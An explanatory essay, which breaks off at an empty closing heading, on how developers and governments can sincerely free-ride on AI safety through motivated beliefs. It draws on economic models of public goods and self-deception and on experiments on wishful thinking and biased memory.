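# Motivated beliefs and strategic ignorance: how actors can sincerely free-ride on AI safety

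## What is free-riding on AI safety, and when is it sincere?

Free-riding means benefiting from a protection that others provide while contributing less than one's share. The idea comes from economics, where the usual examples are clean air, disease control and national defence. In AI, the protection comes from safety work on advanced systems, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, guarding it against theft, monitoring its behaviour in use, or holding back a more capable version until its makers know how to control it. This work takes money and time. If it prevents a catastrophe, everyone benefits, including a company that skipped its own tests. The actors most often in question are the companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, and the governments that could regulate them.

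Some free-riders see the danger and leave the expense of safety to their rivals. Others sincerely believe that the danger is slight or that holding back would do no good. The two kinds look alike from outside, but better evidence about the risk might change the minds of the sincere ones, whereas the others already know about the danger.

### Why safety is a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from it, as with a stable climate. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI. A company pays for its own safety measures, but most of the benefit goes to people who pay it nothing. Each company or state can therefore free-ride, benefiting from others' precautions without taking any, and if enough of them do so, the overall level of safety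 falls below what all of them would want. AI scientists from China and the West used the same frame when they met in Venice in 2024, as Gardels describes in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

The free-riding frame fits some harms better than others. Customers pay for a model that doesn't insult them or leak their data, so the seller recovers part of the cost of safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally pushes the product firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The model provider may spend too little, because it doesn't collect the full value its safety work creates further down the chain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the incentive to prevent harm is weakest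 when the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, or falls on third parties. A catastrophe that might happen years later, caused by a model whose maker nobody could identify with certainty, has most of these features.

How much a single contribution achieves depends on how contributions combine, and Blomquist and colleagues distinguish three patterns. Shared testing standards depend on the cumulative effort of many contributors, each of whom adds something. In a "weakest link" problem, unsafe development anywhere endangers everyone, so one careful company achieves little if another is careless. In a "best shot" problem, one breakthrough, such as a reliable method for verifying what a system will do, could serve everybody, so contributors are tempted to wait for someone else to find it. They also warn anyone counting contributions that some safety research makes systems more capable too,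 so a company can present work that mainly serves its own products as a public contribution.

### When an actor pays

A simple rule captures the decision. Suppose that a safety measure costs an actor *c*. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe as the actor believes it to be, *e* the share of that risk that the measure would remove, and *L* the loss that the actor counts. The actor pays if

*p* × *e* × *L* ≥ *c*,

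that is, if the expected loss that the measure averts is at least as large as its cost. Everything below turns on the fact that *p* and *e* are beliefs and that *L* depends on whose losses the actor cares about.

Suppose five actors would each lose 100 in a catastrophe, and each can take a measure that costs 2 and removes a tenth of the risk, so *c* = 2 and *e* = 0.1. (The numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter.) A self-interested actor counts only its own loss, so it sets *L* at 100 and takes the measure if *p* is at least 0.20. An actor that counts everyone's loss sets *L* at 500 and takes the measure if *p* is at least 0.04.

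Now let *p* be 0.10, and suppose that all five actors believe it. Each actor's measure costs it 2, lowers its own expected loss by 1, and lowers the other four actors' expected losses by 4 in total. If all five take their measures, they halve the risk, and each actor saves 5 in expected loss for a net gain of 3. But an actor that skips its measure while the others take theirs saves 4 and spends nothing. Five self-interested actors will therefore all skip, and each will miss out on the net gain of 3.

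When *p* lies between 0.04 and 0.20, a selfish actor needs no false belief about the risk to decline. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives a starker version, in which two players who understand the danger still race to deploy a technology that could ruin both. Each player loses *D* in a catastrophe whoever triggers it, so the loss drops out of the comparison between moving now and waiting, and a larger catastrophe does not slow the race. Neither counts the other's loss, though together they stand to lose 2*D*. The result depends heavily on two assumptions, that the winner takes nearly everything and that the rival is already accelerating, and it is theoretical, with no data on AI companies.

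If an actor with a conscience counts all five losses and believes that *p* is 0.10, it should pay under the rule. To decline and still feel innocent on grounds of low risk, it must believe that *p* is below 0.04. An honest look at the evidence may therefore prevent it from declining with an easy conscience, so it can benefit from optimism in a way the selfish actor cannot.

Most real decision-makers presumably fall somewhere between the two. An actor that gives each of the others' losses a quarter of the weight of its own counts a loss of 200 and has a threshold of 0.10. The more people an actor cares about, the more optimistic it has to be to decline with a good conscience. A catastrophe would hurt far more people than the five developers, and if the total loss were 10,000 instead of 500, an actor that counted all of it would have to believe that *p* was below 0.002.

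The temptation exists only between 0.04 and 0.20. Below 0.04, the rule recommends declining, so none of the five needs an excuse. Above 0.20, the measure is worth its cost even to a selfish actor, so a comforting belief would leave its holder worse off. An actor with an unusually large stake may pay alone for the same reason. One that stood to lose 500 by itself would pay at 0.04 even if it considered only its own losses. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a great power might supply some AI safety in this way, in pursuit of its own interests.

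### Sincere optimism, strategic optimism and honest error

Suppose again that the evidence, fairly weighed, puts *p* at 0.10. Strategic optimism is saying that the risk is low while privately believing it is higher, which is a kind of lying. A chief executive shows it by accepting the 0.10 figure but telling a legislature that the risk is 0.01. A chief executive who believes the risk is 0.01 shows sincere optimism, whatever caused the belief.

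A motivated belief is one that a person holds partly because it is pleasant or useful, and not only because of the evidence. Someone may read the reassuring studies closely, skim the alarming ones, and put the risk at one in a hundred without lying. Honest error is also sincere, but self-interest plays no part in it. The person weighed the available evidence well and was still wrong, or made a mistake unrelated to the cost of safety. A rough test is whether the person would have reached the same conclusion if safety had been free, though nobody can observe what a real executive would have concluded in that case.

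A motivated belief can be true, since having a stake in a conclusion doesn't make it false. Sincere optimism can also be correct. If the risk really is one in a hundred, an optimist in the five-actor example does nothing wrong by declining to contribute. Here, free-riding is sincere when an actor contributes less than its share and really holds an excusing belief, meaning one that would make the shortfall blameless if it were true.

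Bénabou, Falk and Tirole (2018), in *Narratives, Imperatives, and Moral Reasoning*, show why excusing beliefs are worth having. In their model a person can pay a cost *c* to benefit others. Leaving aside problems of self-control, a well-meaning person pays if

*v* × *x* + *μ* × *g* > *c*,

where *x* is the benefit to others as the person perceives it, *v* is how much the person cares about it, *g* is the improvement in image that comes from paying, and *μ* is how much image matters. The image may be the one that others have of the person or the person's own. If *x* is large, good people pay and bad people don't, so anyone who declines looks bad. If *x* is small enough, good people decline too, and declining no longer reveals anything. An argument that shrinks *x* therefore lets someone keep both the money and the good name. It doesn't have to be true, and it works as long as the listener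 finds a grain of truth in it. Bénabou and colleagues cite experiments that bear out parts of the model, but those involve matters such as charitable gifts, electric shocks and the killing of laboratory mice, a long way from decisions about AI. How a person could come to believe such an argument, and not merely use it, takes a further theory of belief.

### Four excusing beliefs

On AI, four beliefs can do this work. Each of them changes *p* or *e*, and the example shows how far each must go to excuse an actor that counts all five losses when the evidence puts *p* at 0.10:

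- **The danger is small.** The actor puts *p* below 0.04.
- **My share of it is small.** Most of the danger comes from elsewhere, so the measure would remove less than 0.04 of the total risk, where the true figure is 0.1.
- **The matter is already in hand.** Existing precautions, the actor's own or somebody else's, have already removed more than 60% of the risk.
- **My restraint would change nothing, because others will go on.** The chance that a rival fills the gap, and so undoes the benefit, is above 60%.

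The second and fourth routes are easy to confuse. A small start-up may be right that it adds little to the danger even if nobody replaces it. A leading developer can't plausibly claim that, but it can say that a competitor would soon build whatever it declined to build. Bénabou and colleagues list a familiar form of this excuse ("if I don't do it, someone else will"), along with playing down the harm. They add a fifth route, exaggerating the cost. In the example, an actor that accepted the evidence and put *p* at 0.10 would still be excused if it believed the measure cost more than 5. A government reasons in roughly this way if it is convinced that any slowdown would give a rival lasting dominance.

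The fourth belief can be self-fulfilling. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, both race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and restraint can hold even between firms that care only about profit. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can last. A firm that expects its rival to race then does best to race too, and if the rival expects the same, both turn out to be right. In this model each firm can respond to the other, whereas Tan's players face a rival already at full speed and cannot usefully respond. That difference explains much of the papers' disagreement about whether a greater danger restrains a race. Fudenberg and Koh also note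 that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms counted any of the harm to society, which is the same as raising *L* in the rule.

In September 2026, public views on *p* ranged widely. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips train many of the leading models, said of 2030 that "There is 0% chance that's going to be the end of the world", in an interview quoted by Financial Express. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the frontier developer Anthropic that works on making AI systems do what people intend, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, speaking for himself. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, an Axios article, compares his estimate with earlier ones: 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that things go "really, really badly". Anthropic continues to develop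 AI despite Hubinger's and Amodei's estimates.

These numbers measure different things. Huang's concerns 2030, Hubinger's runs to about 2036, and Amodei's covers outcomes short of extinction. Someone could consistently hold both Huang's view and Hubinger's. Under the rule, though, any positive *p* obliges an actor to pay once the loss it counts is large enough, and only a *p* of zero excuses it no matter how many people it counts. We can't infer from this why Huang believes *p* is zero, or whether he would believe it if he ran a company that sold something else.

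Other statements from the same weeks concern the remaining beliefs. Hindustan Times, in *‘0 per cent chance’*, reported that Huang also said the industry should go as fast as it can but never ship unsafe products. On that view, ordinary care before release is already enough to manage the risk. Amazon told reporters that it saw no need to choose between progress and safety. President Donald Trump called worries about AI risk a "hoax", which concerns the danger, and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", which concerns what would be lost by holding back.

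Each side suspected the other's motives. Huang suggested that some of the companies calling for a slowdown wanted relief from legal liability, and critics read Hubinger's warning as marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing. Pessimism can also be an excuse for doing nothing, because if catastrophe is certain whatever anyone does, *e* is zero and nobody has a reason to pay for safety. France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, made a similar point when reporters asked him about the warnings, saying that definitive statements can "serve as a way to escape collective responsibility".

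## Why would anyone come to believe what suits them?

Wanting to believe something is usually not enough to make a person believe it. Someone late for an appointment would like the icy road to be safe, but she can still see the ice. In standard economics, she has no reason even to want the belief, because being wrong about the world can only lead her to worse choices. In the five-actor example, a comforting belief left its holder worse off for the same reason when the chance of catastrophe, given the evidence, was above 0.20.

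Economists who model motivated belief change one assumption by letting people care about their beliefs directly, so fear of an accident makes them worse off even if the accident never happens. A false belief can then benefit its holder, and the question is how much false belief a person can sustain.

### Workers who stop seeing the danger

George Akerlof and William Dickens built the classic model in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982). Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their actions clash with their beliefs. The workers in the model start with accurate beliefs, and some take a hazardous job because it pays more. Feeling afraid at work is unpleasant, so these workers come to believe the job is safe. They then see no use for the safety equipment on sale and go without it, but their risk of an accident is unchanged.

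In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) describe the workers as choosing an industry knowing that they will later distort their own view of its hazards. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Dickens taught as an undergraduate, writes more bluntly in *The Contributions of William T. Dickens*, on his blog Bet On It, that fully rational people deliberately choose to be irrational.

Suppose the equipment costs 50 and would spare a worker an expected loss of 80. (The numbers in this and later examples are invented.) A worker who thinks the hazard is a quarter of its true size values the equipment at 20, declines it and ends up 30 worse off. A law requiring everyone to use the equipment would make him 30 better off. Akerlof and Dickens concluded, according to the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), that safety legislation is needed to restore Pareto optimality, a state in which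 nobody can gain without somebody else losing. They defended compulsory state pensions in the same way. The argument assumes that legislators see the danger more clearly than the workers do, but legislators could misjudge it for the same psychological reasons.

Evidence on workers only partly supports the model. Econlib, an online economics library, reports a survey of 496 workers in which 24% of those in the safest industries called their jobs dangerous, against 100% in industries such as logging and meat products. That is evidence against a general blindness to danger, although a logger can call logging dangerous and still underestimate the risk. In *Risk Perception, Dread, and the Value of Statistical Life*, Singleton (2024) compared workers' reports of their exposure to death on the job with actual fatality rates. Among workers without a high school diploma the two were almost unrelated,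 which is consistent with underrating the risk in more dangerous occupations. They matched best among more educated workers and for harmful substances, which people especially dread. The result for harmful substances fits poorly with Akerlof and Dickens's model, in which fear drives denial.

People can misjudge danger without any motive to do so. *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Research on Workplace Injuries?* (Seabury, Reville and colleagues, 2005) reviews studies in which construction workers and railway shunters underrated the risks of routine tasks and overrated those of unfamiliar ones. Vivid events come to mind more easily than daily hazards, which would explain the pattern without any wish to feel safe. The review also discusses the hypothesis that workers start out badly informed and learn the true risk on the job, which reverses the order of events in the Akerlof–Dickens model.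 That kind of learning requires accidents or near misses. Other research in the review found that people who work beside a hazard for a long time without harm grow more confident that they can control it, and everybody has that sort of experience with a catastrophe that has never happened.

### How much optimism is worth having

Brunnermeier and Parker extended the idea from fear to expectations of every kind. People in their model get anticipatory utility, the pleasure or dread felt now at the thought of one's future prospects. Optimism increases the pleasure, but people must act on the beliefs they hold, and optimists act less well. Nobody can enjoy expecting to be rich tomorrow while saving like someone who expects to be poor. In the two-period version, a person's well-being is

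*W* = ½ × (the payoff she expects) + ½ × (the payoff she gets on average).

She always takes the action that looks best to her, so her beliefs affect both halves of the sum. "Optimal expectations" are the beliefs that make *W* as large as possible. Brunnermeier and Parker treat the distortion as hard-wired and unconscious, not as something anyone works out.

A little optimism nearly always benefits the believer, because small errors usually do little harm. Suppose a company's ideal safety budget is 100, and that falling short by 10 causes a loss of 1, by 20 a loss of 4 and by 30 a loss of 9. Losses usually follow this pattern near a best choice, growing with the square of the error. Suppose also that every 10 of shortfall goes with a more optimistic view of the risk, worth 3 in peace of mind. The best shortfall is then 15, which brings 4.5 in peace of mind for a loss of 2.25. At 30, the loss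 cancels the benefit. If the peace of mind were worth much less, the best shortfall would be smaller, but never zero. The same reasoning explains why beliefs are more accurate where mistakes do more harm. Brunnermeier and Parker point to weather forecasters and the people who set gambling odds, who predict very accurately.

In their model of investors, everyone starts out identical, with the same evidence, and can either buy a risky asset or bet against it. In one example, the true chance of the good outcome is 0.75. In equilibrium, 78% of the investors put it at 0.82 and buy, while the other 22% put it at 0.38 and bet against, so nobody holds the correct figure. Each group holds the belief that makes its own bet more comfortable. Two people can therefore disagree sharply without differing in information, intelligence or taste. In arguments about risk, this makes pessimism as open to suspicion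 as optimism when the pessimist has bet on things going badly.

### Hope, self-image and usefulness

In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, the only benefit of a false belief is that it makes the future look better, and any effect on a person's actions is a loss. Bénabou and Tirole's *Mindful Economics* (2016) adds other motives. People like to think of themselves as able and decent, whatever the future holds. Beliefs can also be useful because of the actions they cause. Someone who tends to give up early may do better if she overrates a long project's chances, because confidence keeps her at it. A person who believes her own pitch is also more persuasive, and the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers has proposed that this is why humans can deceive themselves at all. These motives could all affect the founder of an AI company, for whom a low estimate of the risk would ease worry, make the work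 look honourable and make the founder more convincing to investors. This application is a guess, and Bénabou and Tirole offer no evidence on AI.

A person receives information before she uses it, and she can tamper with it in between. She may avoid sources that might hold bad news, as many people at risk of Huntington's disease do when they refuse a free, accurate and anonymous test. If the bad news reaches her anyway, she can give it little attention, read it as ambiguous, or forget it. Bénabou and Tirole treat these as equivalent in their model because the warning fails to change her belief in each case. She can also manufacture evidence through her own conduct, like the patient who pushes himself through a strenuous day and takes this as proof that nothing is wrong.

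Skill at reasoning offers limited protection against motivated beliefs. Ordinary errors of reasoning tend to fade with education and practice, but Bénabou and Tirole cite experiments in which the most numerate people rationalised more than others on charged subjects such as climate change, and less than others on neutral ones. People who reason well are good at finding flaws in studies whose conclusions they dislike.

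People are more tempted to believe what suits them when they already have more at stake. Bénabou and Tirole consider someone who owns an asset that she cannot easily sell, such as a house, a specialised skill or a professional identity, and that will be worth more if the news is good. The more of it she holds, the more a warning hurts and the stronger her incentive to deny it. Once she has persuaded herself that the asset will be valuable, she invests more in it, which raises her stake further.

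### What self-knowledge does to self-deception

People often know their own weaknesses, and a person who knows that she tends to forget bad news has reason to distrust her memory when it contains none. Bénabou and Tirole work this out for a Bayesian, someone who revises beliefs by the rules of probability.

Take one of the five actors, which would lose 100 in a catastrophe. Suppose that one time in five the evidence turns out alarming and puts the risk at 0.30, and that otherwise it puts the risk at 0.05. The actor always buries alarming evidence, so it never remembers any. If it had no idea of this habit, it would take its clear memory at face value and believe 0.05. If it knows the habit, it realises that it would remember nothing alarming in either case, so its memory is no guide, and it has to fall back on the average:

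0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10.

The actor has partly fooled itself, since the evidence supported 0.30. Knowing its own tendencies doesn't let it recover the evidence it discarded.

The limit depends on how common alarming evidence is, because burying a warning gives little excuse to someone who knows that warnings are usual. If alarming evidence came four times in five, the same calculation would give a belief of 0.25, at which even a selfish actor would buy the safety measure.

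Bénabou and Tirole also find that the habit of censoring bad news reinforces itself. A person who is honest with herself can trust good news and act on it boldly, which makes it dangerous for her to censor the bad. Someone who knows she censors bad news never quite trusts good news, so she hedges, and further censoring does her less harm.

### A worked example of dread

When the alarming evidence arrives, the actor can accept that the risk is 0.30, or suppress the evidence and believe it is 0.10. The safety measure still costs 2 and removes a tenth of the risk, and the 0.30 already accounts for what the other four actors do. The actor dreads the loss it expects, and this dread is as bad as losing *s* times that amount. If *s* were 0.5, expecting to lose 30 would feel as bad now as losing 15.

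An actor that faces the truth pays 2 for the measure, which lowers the risk to 0.27. Its expected loss is then 27 and its dread is 27*s*, for a total of 29 + 27*s*. An actor in denial thinks the measure would save it only 1, so it doesn't pay. Its real expected loss is 30, but it feels dread as if the loss were 10, for a total of 30 + 10*s*. Denial adds 1 to its material losses but spares it 17*s* of dread, so the actor is better off in denial if *s* is above 1/17, or about 0.06.

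Without dread, this actor would have paid out of self-interest. A very mild dislike of bad prospects is enough to stop it, and most of the harm falls on the other four actors. Because the risk stays 0.03 higher, they lose 3 each in expectation, or 12 in total.

Compare a single actor that bears the whole loss of 500. The belief that sufficed as an excuse before no longer does, because 0.10 × 0.1 × 500 = 5, which is more than the measure costs. This actor could enjoy the comfort of underrating the risk and buy the measure anyway, as a homeowner can think a fire unlikely and still insure the house. Denial does harm here only if it somehow leads the actor to skip the measure. On that assumption, the two cases compare like this:

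| Loss to the actor | Facing 0.30 and paying | Believing 0.10 and not paying | Denial is cheaper if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29 + 27*s* | 30 + 10*s* | *s* is above about 0.06 |
| 500 | 137 + 135*s* | 150 + 50*s* | *s* is above about 0.15 |

An actor that bears all the damage has five times as much to dread as one that shares it. It still needs a stronger aversion before denial leaves it better off, because it loses 13 from its mistake instead of 1. Sharing the damage therefore reduces the harm that self-deception does to the person deceived. The figures for a loss of 500 also apply to an actor that would lose only 100 itself but feels everyone's loss as its own.

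A voter loses little by holding a mistaken political opinion, because one vote almost never decides an election. Bénabou and Tirole caution that such opinions still have personal consequences, since people judge themselves and each other by them. A developer convinced that rivals would replace anything it held back is in much the same position as the voter. It thinks its own choice decides nothing, so it has little reason to check whether its other beliefs about the risk are right.

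Even for the actor with 100 to lose, denial looks attractive only when the bad news comes in. A habit of burying alarming evidence also makes the actor worse off when the evidence is reassuring, because it then believes 0.10 although the evidence supported 0.05. Averaged over both kinds of evidence, the actor's loss is 10 + 10*s*, against 9.8 + 9.4*s* for an actor that always faces the facts, so the habit is worse at every value of *s*. An actor that understood this before the evidence came in would want a rule that kept it from looking away. Akerlof and Dickens's workers have the same reason to welcome a safety law before they take the job.

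### What the models leave open

All of this is theory, with some evidence from building sites and railways and none from AI companies. The size of *s* matters most, and the models assume it. Brunnermeier and Parker's formula gives anticipated and actual payoffs equal weight, which amounts to setting *s* at 1, far above either threshold in the table. They chose equal weights for simplicity, and an earlier version of their paper allowed other weights. Bénabou and Tirole say that the shape of such preferences is ultimately an empirical question. An executive who thinks about catastrophe for ten minutes a month may feel almost no dread, in which case the example predicts that she will face the evidence and pay, while a frightened executive would look away.

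It is also unclear how far people can shift their beliefs to suit themselves. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, almost the only limit is the harm done by bad decisions. People can't believe in something impossible, such as winning a lottery they never entered, but they can believe that a possible event is impossible. Brunnermeier and Parker accept that real beliefs are probably less free than that. In Bénabou and Tirole's account, a person must not notice that she is deceiving herself, although they think that "the thinnest of veils" will often do. The actor in the example avoids buying the measure only if it can get its belief below 0.20. If the evidence were so plain that nobody could believe less than 0.25, the actor would buy the measure however much it dreaded the future. The evidence on AI risk probably leaves more room than that, since well-informed people disagree widely about how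 large the risk is.

It is unclear whether a company or a state has beliefs in this sense. In these models, one person reads the warning, feels the dread, decides and pays. In a company, an engineer may read the warning, a chief executive decide and the shareholders pay, while the company itself feels no dread. Bénabou and Tirole apply their theory to organisations through their members, and suggest that misperceptions at the top of a hierarchy tend to spread down it. The most defensible reading of "the company believes the risk is low" is that the people who can commit its money believe it. For a government, those people include ministers, officials and, indirectly, voters. The models don't specify what a company or a state believes when those people disagree, or when it acts on an estimate that none of them holds.

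## Does having a stake change what people believe?

The models of motivated belief imply that a person with money or reputation at stake will judge a danger differently from a bystander who sees the same evidence. Comparing AI executives with outside critics can't test this, because optimists are more likely to become AI executives. Experimenters avoid the problem by assigning stakes at random. If people who gain from an outcome then rate it more likely than people who lose from it, the stake must have changed their beliefs, or at least what they report.

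### Farmers and bakers

Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, showed 145 Oxford students twelve charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict a later price for each. In half the sessions the students were "farmers", who earned more if the price turned out high, and in the other half they were "bakers", who earned more if it turned out low. Everyone saw the same charts and could earn a bonus for accuracy, and no prediction could affect the price. Farmers predicted £452 more than bakers on average, about 4% of the range of prices (£4,000 to £16,000). A gap that large would very rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0002).

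The students had some reason to predict prices that would be bad for them. A cautious farmer, for example, could insure herself by predicting a low price, so that she collected the bonus when her wheat sold badly. Mayraz excluded thirteen students who admitted to shading their answers on purpose, and including them lowers the gap to £390. If students had found the task hopeless and put down whatever number they liked, the least confident should have shown the largest gap, but theirs was £276, compared with £628 among the more confident.

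The gap was also larger when the evidence was less clear. It was £635 in the six charts that students found hardest to predict and £269 in the other six.

Mayraz then raised the largest possible accuracy bonus from £1 to £2 or £5 in some sessions. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, people trade off the pleasure of a biased belief against the losses it causes, so a bonus five times as large should cut the bias to a fifth. The last column below applies that rule to the £1 result.

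| Largest accuracy bonus | Gap between farmers and bakers | Gap expected if people balance pleasure against cost |
|---|---|---|
| £1 | £298 | £298 |
| £2 | £569 | £149 |
| £5 | £645 | £60 |

The increase in the middle column may be chance, but the data are hard to square with the decline in the last one (p = 0.014). The two theories differ by a single term. Let *κ* be the amount of a student's pay that rides on the price, *σ*² her uncertainty about it (the variance of her forecast), and *α* the size of the accuracy bonus. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model her forecast shifts by

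*η*/(1 − *η*) × *κσ*²/*α*,

where *η* is the weight she gives to anticipation. In Mayraz's own model it shifts by

*ψ* × *κσ*²,

where *ψ* measures how optimistic a person she is. The accuracy bonus is missing from the second formula because Mayraz treats wishful thinking as a flaw in how people form beliefs, and not as a bargain they strike with themselves.

That difference matters for catastrophic risk. For an event that either happens or doesn't, Mayraz's model multiplies the odds of a loss *L* by e^(−*ψL*). Suppose that *ψ* is 0.003 in the five-actor example, where the evidence puts the risk at 0.10. A selfish actor counts a loss of 100 and comes to believe the risk is 0.076. It would have declined the safety measure anyway, since its threshold is 0.20. An actor that counts everyone's loss, 500, comes to believe the risk is 0.024. It would have adopted the measure at 0.10, but now declines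 because its threshold is 0.04. In this model, an actor that cares about more people underrates the danger more. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the students in Mayraz's experiment had only a few pounds at stake and the formula may not hold for larger losses.

An attempt to repeat the experiment gave the opposite result. Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022), in *Farmers and Bakers*, recruited 181 people online and added a neutral group. Bakers predicted prices $427 higher than farmers did, so each group expected the outcome that would hurt it. The neutral group's predictions fell in between. Only farmers with a high tolerance for risk were optimistic.

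This conference paper doesn't overturn Mayraz's result. It describes a fixed fee and a $10 reward for accuracy, but no payment that depended on the price, so the farmers' profits seem to have been imaginary. The standard errors in its main regression are also zero, which suggests a mistake in the calculation. But the reversal does show that telling people to imagine a stake is not enough to make them hopeful.

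Huseynov and colleagues also ran a version with working cattle producers, who watched videos of bulls and predicted their market prices in the role of buyer or seller. The producers' predictions were biased toward optimism, but the bias disappeared once they received data on each bull's breeding value. This fits the difference Mayraz found between hard and easy charts.

### Fear of a shock

Wheat prices involve hope more than dread, but the actor in the example buried alarming evidence out of dread. Four preregistered experiments, with 1,114 participants in total, were designed to create dread. Participants earned money for identifying which of two types of pattern appeared on a screen. One type meant that a mild electric shock, or in later experiments a loss of money, might follow after a short wait. Their answers could not prevent it, so the best policy was to report what they saw.

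Participants were worse at recognising patterns that signalled a threat, especially when the pattern was ambiguous. The bias disappeared when the pattern signalled a gain, which suggests that fear caused it. Higher pay for accuracy helped only when more effort could make the pattern clearer. Seeing the danger clearly could only make participants more afraid, and much the same is true of a developer convinced that rivals will build whatever it holds back.

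People don't distort every belief that affects their mood. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) concerns news that makes people feel better or worse about the world but is of little use to them, such as a fall in deaths from childhood cancer. It reports that people did not trust the good news too readily. The paper contrasts this with politically charged facts. A high murder rate under President Obama is bad news for everyone, but it is useful to a Republican who wants to believe that Obama's policies failed.

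People may not become biased about AI risk just because a belief is comforting. A member of the public might like to hear that AI is safe and still weigh the evidence fairly, but that may be harder for an engineer whose salary, career and self-respect depend on the answer.

### News about oneself

Most experiments on motivated belief concern self-image, because researchers can easily give people good or bad news about themselves. Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave people feedback on their intelligence and their looks. After good news, people revised their beliefs much as probability theory says they should. After bad news, they took little account of how strong the evidence was, revised their beliefs unpredictably, and became averse to learning more. When the task involved nothing personal, people responded to good and bad news in the same way. Möbius and colleagues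 (2022), in *Managing Self-Confidence*, likewise found that people gave much more weight to good news about their abilities than to bad news, and that they revised their beliefs too little after either kind of news. Both errors were much smaller when the task had nothing to do with their ability.

A small asymmetry of this kind could add up. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that her company's safety method works or fails, and that each test of it points the right way two times in three. One good result and one bad one should cancel out. Each should double the odds in its own direction, but suppose she multiplies them by 1.7 after a good result and by only 1.4 after a bad one. After one of each she puts the chance that the method works at 0.55, and after five of each at 0.73, though the evidence is still evenly balanced. (The numbers are invented.)

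Later studies cast doubt on whether the asymmetry exists. Coutts compared how people responded to news about their own qualities, news about their money and news that meant nothing to them. People revised their beliefs with the same asymmetry in all three cases, even the neutral one, where they had no motive for it. Barron's *Belief updating* tested purely financial stakes, and Zimmermann (2019), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, lists an earlier version of that work among the studies that found no asymmetry. Zimmermann's own data also show little asymmetry.

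Zimmermann did find that the effect of bad news on people's beliefs fades. In his main experiment, 339 people took an intelligence test in Bonn. Most of them then learned whether they had scored higher or lower than each of three people picked at random from their group of ten. Two people with the same rank could get different feedback depending on who was picked, so any difference between their beliefs comes from the feedback, not their ability. Zimmermann asked some participants right away how likely they thought they were to be in the top half of their group, and asked others a month later.

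| | Straight afterwards | One month later |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in confidence after good news | 11 points | 11 points |
| Fall in confidence after bad news | 14 points | 4 points |

A control group that received no feedback did not change its average estimate over the month, so time alone doesn't explain the recovery.

Zimmermann tested memory directly in a further group of 119 people. Twenty minutes after the feedback, all but one remembered it. After a month, 91% of those who had received good news recalled it correctly, compared with 50% of those who had received bad news, and the errors tended to be flattering. Other researchers have since tested people in low moods, and what those people remembered fitted motivated memory rather than the other possible explanation, that people in a good mood recall pleasant things more easily whatever they want to believe.

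Payment made a difference in Zimmermann's study, although Mayraz's bonus had not. When Zimmermann substantially raised the reward for remembering correctly, people recalled bad news that they otherwise seemed to have forgotten. Bad news also kept more of its effect when he told people, after the feedback, that he would pay them in a month for an accurate estimate of their rank. The electric shock experiments suggest a reason for the difference. Zimmermann's participants could search their memories, and some of the participants facing a shock could look harder at the pattern, but Mayraz's students had already seen everything the chart could tell them. If so, payment corrects a bias when effort can turn up better evidence, but does little when the evidence is unclear. Only a few experiments support this explanation.

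### Beliefs that excuse

Unlike the experiments above, *Conveniently Upset* (Di Tella et al., 2015) studied beliefs that could excuse treating another person badly, in this case by taking their money. One player decided how many tokens to take from a partner, while the partner could accept a bribe that shrank the total. The experimenters quietly allowed some players to take more than others. Players who could take more did so, and they were also more likely to believe that their partner would accept the bribe. The two groups had the same information about their partners and differed only in how much they could take.

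This experiment is the closest laboratory parallel to the fourth excusing belief, that restraint would change nothing because others will go on. A developer that believes its rivals would behave recklessly anyway can feel less guilty about rushing. However, the players thought worse of strangers they knew nothing about, whereas developers know a good deal about their rivals and can sometimes check what they do.

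### Bankers and chemical workers

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely assign stakes at random, but they can look at what people do with their own money. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng and colleagues (2014) examined the home purchases of mid-level managers in securitisation, the business of packaging mortgages for sale to investors. If these managers had known that house prices would soon collapse, they would presumably have sold their homes or put off buying. In 2004–2006 the average manager did neither, and some groups bought more aggressively than people in comparable professions.

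This is good evidence against strategic optimism, since few people pay a large sum of their own money to keep up a lie. It's weaker evidence that the managers' jobs distorted their beliefs. They may have made the same honest mistake as millions of home buyers, or people who already trusted the housing market may have been more likely to go into the business.

By contrast, chemical workers in one study accepted warnings about hazardous substances even though they had jobs to protect. In *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling*, Viscusi and O'Connor (1984) showed workers at chemical plants a warning label and asked them to imagine that the labelled substance would replace the ones they handled. Workers who saw labels for dangerous substances, such as asbestos, raised their estimates of the risk, and they wanted more pay or were more inclined to leave. Workers who saw the label for sodium bicarbonate,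 which is harmless, lowered their estimates.

The result is evidence against a strong reading of Akerlof and Dickens's model but doesn't refute it. Workers in the model deny a danger they have already accepted, whereas the chemical workers were judging a change that had not yet happened and could still demand higher pay for it. The labels were also short and specific. A warning that asbestos causes cancer leaves much less room for interpretation than a warning that some future AI system might escape its developers' control.

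### Tests closer to AI

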